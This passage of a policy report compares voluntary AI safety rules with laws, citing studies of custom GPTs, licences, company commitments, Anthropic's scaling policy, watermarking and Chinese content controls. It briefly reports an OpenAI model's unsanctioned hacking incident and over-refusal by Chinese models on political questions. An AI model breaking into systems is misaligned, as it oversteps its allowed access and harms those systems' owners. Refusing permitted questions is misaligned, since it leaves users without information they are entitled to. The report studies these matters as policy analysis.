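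| Tell users it is AI | Meta recommends it | Anthropic requires it for consumer chatbots; OpenAI bans deception | The EU requires it unless obvious. California and New York require it for companions, and California bans misleading sales bots |
| Human review | OpenAI recommends it wherever possible | Anthropic and OpenAI require it for certain high-stakes uses | EU data protection law gives a right to it for some significant decisions, and the AI Act adds oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027. Some US states require it in health care |
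| User reporting | Meta and OpenAI recommend it | Not generally required | China requires a complaints channel. The EU names reporting as one possible safeguard against banned images |

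## Do voluntary rules work, and do mandatory ones work better?

Voluntary rules have changed what the largest providers do, mainly where the changes were affordable or good for business. There is less evidence about developers, and most of it is discouraging. Most mandatory rules are too new to judge fairly, although at least one large provider reacted within days to the EU's deadline for marking AI-generated content. Laws have weaknesses too, because legislatures also give way to industry and a company can obey a rule without making anyone safer.

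### Do developers follow the advice?

No one seems to have counted how many products run a moderation tool, which would be the most direct test of the guides. The evidence comes instead from related studies, such as those of what companies publish about their safeguards and whether chatbots obey a marketplace's rules.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what companies had published about 30 widely used AI agents by the end of 2025. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Nine had no documented guardrails, and the makers of 25 had published no results from internal safety tests. The researchers read documents and didn't test the agents, so an agent without documented guardrails may still have them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries,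 but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave disclosure to those businesses. If the appliance firm used such a platform, its one programmer would have to switch the guardrails on for them to protect the firm's customers.

OpenAI's GPT Store is a marketplace for custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people make by giving ChatGPT instructions, documents and tools. Its rules are binding, and OpenAI reviews each chatbot before publication, so compliance should be better than with advice alone. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 of these chatbots, and 58.7 per cent gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's policy. The rate was 98.0 per cent for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4 per cent for those about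 cybersecurity. The researchers found the chatbots by searching for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework", so these rates don't describe the store as a whole.

The researchers then put the same questions to GPT-4, which also failed in 348 of the 382 cases where they could compare it with a failing chatbot. Most of the developers had apparently inherited the problem from GPT-4 and not corrected it. This weakens the providers' argument that developers are best placed to deal with such risks, since OpenAI could have fixed most of these failures in GPT-4 itself.

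When Rodriguez and colleagues reported the violations, OpenAI directed them to a public form that handles one chatbot at a time. Two weeks later, seven of the reported chatbots were gone. The automated test cost $10.06 in total, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. At that price, OpenAI could test 100,000 chatbots for about $1,300, so the cost of finding violations is a weak reason for leaving them in the store. Its staff would still have to look at the chatbots that failed.

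Developers seem to comply better with a rule that anybody can check at a glance. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy, but it doesn't review the policy's contents. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found a working link for 92 of 109 outside domains, or 84 per cent. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* compared privacy policies with the data that 5,286 GPTs could pass to outside services, and found that only 15 per cent of the policies disclosed all of it.

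App stores also enforce their rules more readily after someone else has found the violations. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, in Apple's and Google's stores. Each company removed more than two dozen after the group and CNBC contacted them, according to the group's later report, *Dangerous by Design*. That report led Apple to remove another 15 apps and Google seven. Google repeatedly tests apps after approving them and reviews thousands for this kind of abuse, according to Android Developers Blog (2026). These are image apps, and the stores have far more control over them than a model provider has over a shop's chatbot.

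### Licence terms that get lost

Researchers can study compliance with open-weight model licences on a much larger scale, because they can search public code for the models and the licence files that should come with them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into about 136,000 software repositories and judged that 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. Licences written for machine learning often restrict what people may use a model for, but only 0.4 per cent of the repositories that used a model with such a licence kept a licence of that type.

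The result depends heavily on how researchers define a conflict. The rate was 3.2 per cent when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same links, partly because those rules were written for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use. A developer can also release its own code under a permissive licence and pass on the model's restrictions separately. The study therefore shows that developers often fail to pass on licence terms, but it can't show how many used a model for something its licence forbids.

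In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found at least one licence conflict in 52 per cent of the supply chains they built from 12,180 repositories and 3,988 models, counting a missing licence as a possible conflict. They also cite an earlier study that found incompatible licences in 72.91 per cent of 1,846 GitHub projects, so this carelessness is not limited to AI. They reported 60 conflicts to the people responsible, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight of those by the time the paper was written.

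Applications often fail to meet even the undemanding terms of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether applications kept the copyright notices of the models they used. Where the model came with a complete licence and notice, 5.75 per cent of applications preserved the notice. But 95.8 per cent of the permissively labelled models lacked the full licence text, so most developers had little to pass on.

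These terms don't concern safety, but they suggest that a provider who writes a safety rule into a licence can't assume it will reach whoever builds the final product. Meta wrote such a rule when it told Llama 3 developers to disclose known dangers.

### How well providers keep their promises

Researchers know more about providers, because there are few of them and they publish more. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having outsiders attack their models, protecting model weights from theft and reporting what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored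 every indicator separately and agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the team discussed the disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports can't produce an average that high. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights.

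Some of the high scores also mean little. Several companies earned full marks for watermarking audio and images because none of their models produce either. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. The audit can't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

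At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since it published the first one. By that count, at least eight of the 20 signatories had not adopted such a framework by March 2026, a year after the deadline they had agreed to.

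Published frameworks have also scored poorly in outside assessments. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit group, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent, largely because hardly any framework states in numbers how much risk is acceptable. That December, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, also graded what companies do, and none got better than a C+.

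The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, suggests that companies can become less open again. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing and what happens after release, including how people use the models. Developers and researchers need the post-release information to find out whether a safeguard works in practice.

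### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best single test of two common claims about voluntary rules, that they adapt well and that companies weaken them under competition. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, and to pause if it couldn't do so in time.

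Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Because the exception was in a footnote, many readers thought the promise was firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

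Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, changed the policy as follows:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if safeguards could not keep risk acceptable | No longer implied |
| Stronger safeguards in future | Promised, unless rivals did without them | Depend on rivals adopting them or on Anthropic having a clear lead |
| Stopping governments from stealing model weights | Part of a higher safety level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
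| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Plans | Higher safety levels left largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals, none of them binding |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, some safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It also argued that pausing while others continued would let less careful companies take the lead.

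The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A regulator that relies on companies to classify their own models would face the same problem.

Williams and Freund, who assessed the change for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reacted negatively at first and then grew more favourable. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop a promise openly than to keep one it would break, and they valued the new reports. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

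Anthropic's record supports both claims about voluntary rules, but for different parts of its policy. It kept the safeguards it had already built at what it calls reasonable cost, and it says the policy pushed it to build them. It also replaced thresholds that weren't working without waiting for a legislature, and had reached version 3.4 by July. But it gave up its most demanding promise before that promise had ever forced it to stop, and it cited competition as one of its reasons.

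OpenAI paused some training for two weeks over Astra, which is a partial counterexample because it shows that a voluntary framework can delay a company's work. But two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and the Hugging Face break-in had put OpenAI under pressure unrelated to its framework.

### The early record of the laws

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the EU's AI Office has been able to fine model providers for four. Because the rules are so new, the absence of a fine is weak evidence about whether they work. Outsiders also can't yet count the incidents companies have reported in California, because the reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary isn't due until 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated California's implementation of the law as a matter of choices with consequences well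 beyond the state.

Rules that a company writes for itself can be hard to enforce, because if the wording is loose, the company can defend itself by offering the more lenient reading. In an early dispute, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this and argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods.

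SB 53 also did not cover the most prominent incident of its first year, the hacking by OpenAI's model. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside the law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 also lost some of its provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

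Colorado's legislature replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Legislators, like Anthropic, have weakened or delayed strict rules before they could be tested. However, legislators have to make such changes in public and by a vote, while a company can revise its own policy quickly.

In the EU, older law has produced more results than the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, partly because nothing stopped children from using it. In 2025 it fined the company behind Replika €5 million and found that the age checks added after the block were still inadequate. The fine took more than two years, but no guide or usage policy had led to a comparable penalty.

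### What a deadline did for watermarks

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is the EU's rule that AI-generated content must carry a mark that software can detect. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators well before the rule applied. Only 38 per cent had adequate watermarking, and 8 per cent labelled deepfakes visibly. Providers already knew how to mark images, but many had customers who preferred images with no sign of their origin.

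Companies were further behind on marking text. Google had marked text from its Gemini apps since 2024, while OpenAI had built a text watermark and decided not to release it. The EU's rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Days later, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after that date would mark all its text by default, and that users couldn't switch the mark off. Given the timing, the law was very likely the reason. The EU's voluntary code on marking gave companies a practical way to meet the new legal requirement.

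To watermark text, a model slightly favours words picked out by a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts how often those words occur. Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of this method on two open-weight models. In prose, watermarking affected quality no more than changing the model's random seed would. In computer code, it reduced the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other, but the detector did little better than chance.

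Short factual answers are also hard to mark, because the model has few suitable words to choose from. If the appliance firm's chatbot ran on a newly released Claude model, "Your refund will arrive on Tuesday" might carry a mark that nobody could detect.

Nobody outside Anthropic or Google can currently check how well the deployed watermarks work. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, but it will control it. Nemecek and colleagues warn that marking could become "an empty compliance ritual" and ask for accredited audits, a shared test and detectors that work across companies. The law got at least one major provider to act where voluntary practice had been patchy, but it isn't yet clear that the result is useful.

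### China's longer record

China has required providers of public AI services to control content since 2023, so it offers a longer record of compulsory filtering. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the required filing with the national internet regulator. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. A state that wants to enforce its rules can therefore act on a larger scale than OpenAI's store, which removed seven chatbots after the researchers' complaint. The regulator's figures don't show how many of the 3,500 products were harmful.

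There is better evidence on how the controls affect answers. In a study published in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the American models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

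This is severe over-blocking for someone who wants to learn about Chinese history, but much of it is what the regulator intended. The study can't separate the effect of legally required controls from that of censored training data or companies' own caution, and it provides little evidence about ordinary subjects such as medicine or refunds. The models also predate the 2025 national standard, which limits needless refusals, so the effect of that limit is still unknown. Still, the results support the general worry that filtering laws make refusal the safer choice for a company when they penalize its model's answers but not its refusals.

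### The case for each side

The best argument for voluntary rules is that the people who write them know the product and can correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic, for example, retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, whereas a statute that fixed the original setting might have kept it in place for years. Rules also have to fit very different products, and legislators are unlikely to know which refund promises a shop's chatbot should leave to an employee.

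Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary rules when the mandatory rule is narrow. The EU's ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent took effect about five months after the July amendments that created it. Voluntary rules can also be slow. The app stores' own policies prohibited nudify apps, but a watchdog still found more than 100 on sale.

The strongest argument for mandatory rules is that they put competitors on equal terms. If the appliance firm pays an employee to check the chatbot's safety advice and a rival doesn't, the rival can charge less, and customers can't see the difference until somebody gets hurt. Anthropic made the same argument about pausing, on a much larger scale. Watermarking is a real example. Some users cancelled their Claude subscriptions in protest at the watermark. A provider that watermarked its text voluntarily would lose such customers to one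 that didn't, but under a common rule they would have fewer alternatives.

A mandatory rule works only if it covers competitors and somebody enforces it. Users can still run an open-weight model without a watermark. A tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, though its makers had published no evidence that it worked.

The other main argument for law is accountability. The researchers who found hundreds of violations had no right to a better answer from OpenAI, so the company could send them to a web form. A regulator can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them. Under voluntary rules, companies also choose what to disclose, which may be why the White House audit found a lot about capabilities but little about security.

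However, compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If documentation and an outside test cost $20,000, that would be 1 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that turns over $2 million, and a negligible share for OpenAI. Heavy duties on all developers could push small firms to abandon useful products or buy everything from a few large suppliers. The US state laws avoid this with their $500 million threshold, which also leaves out nearly every developer. A better solution for developers would be to tie duties to what the product can do, so that fewer apply to a chatbot that answers questions about kettles than to one that approves loans.

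The evidence shows box-ticking under both voluntary and mandatory rules, though it is usually raised as an objection to law. Custom GPTs had privacy policies that left out most of what they should have disclosed, and companies without image models received full marks for watermarking images. People meet the part of a rule that others can see, whoever wrote the rule. Making a rule compulsory won't change this unless somebody also checks what people do, by comparing the privacy policy with the data collected or running a detector on real text.

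### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

California, New York and Illinois combine voluntary and mandatory rules, with fines for providers that break their own safety frameworks. In 2025, Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the approach behind California's SB 53 as "trust, but verify".

These laws keep some advantages of voluntary rules. Companies can update their safeguards as models change, and legislators don't have to define a dangerous score on a test that may be obsolete in a year. The laws also make it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments, because it has to publish material changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length voluntarily, but a company less comfortable with its reasons might not have.

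The mixture of voluntary and mandatory rules has the same main weakness as Anthropic's policy had, which is that it does nothing about a competitor that promised little to begin with. It also rewards companies for promising less. Companies can also keep one document for their voluntary promises and another for their legal duties, so breaking a promise in the better-known voluntary policy may not break the law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. Legislators could limit these problems by setting a few minimum safeguards that every large provider must include and leaving the rest to the companies.

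So far, California relies more on trust than on verification, because SB 53 requires no independent audit. Illinois will have auditors, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that they will need frameworks written precisely enough to make it clear when a developer has violated them.

Developers are outside this arrangement, but a modest version could work for them. A law could require firms whose chatbots give safety advice or handle money to record what they tested, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request. The appliance firm would need little more than a spreadsheet to save its 200 awkward questions and the answers. It would still decide what its chatbot may say about refunds, but if a customer was burned, it could not claim to have tested the chatbot without showing how.
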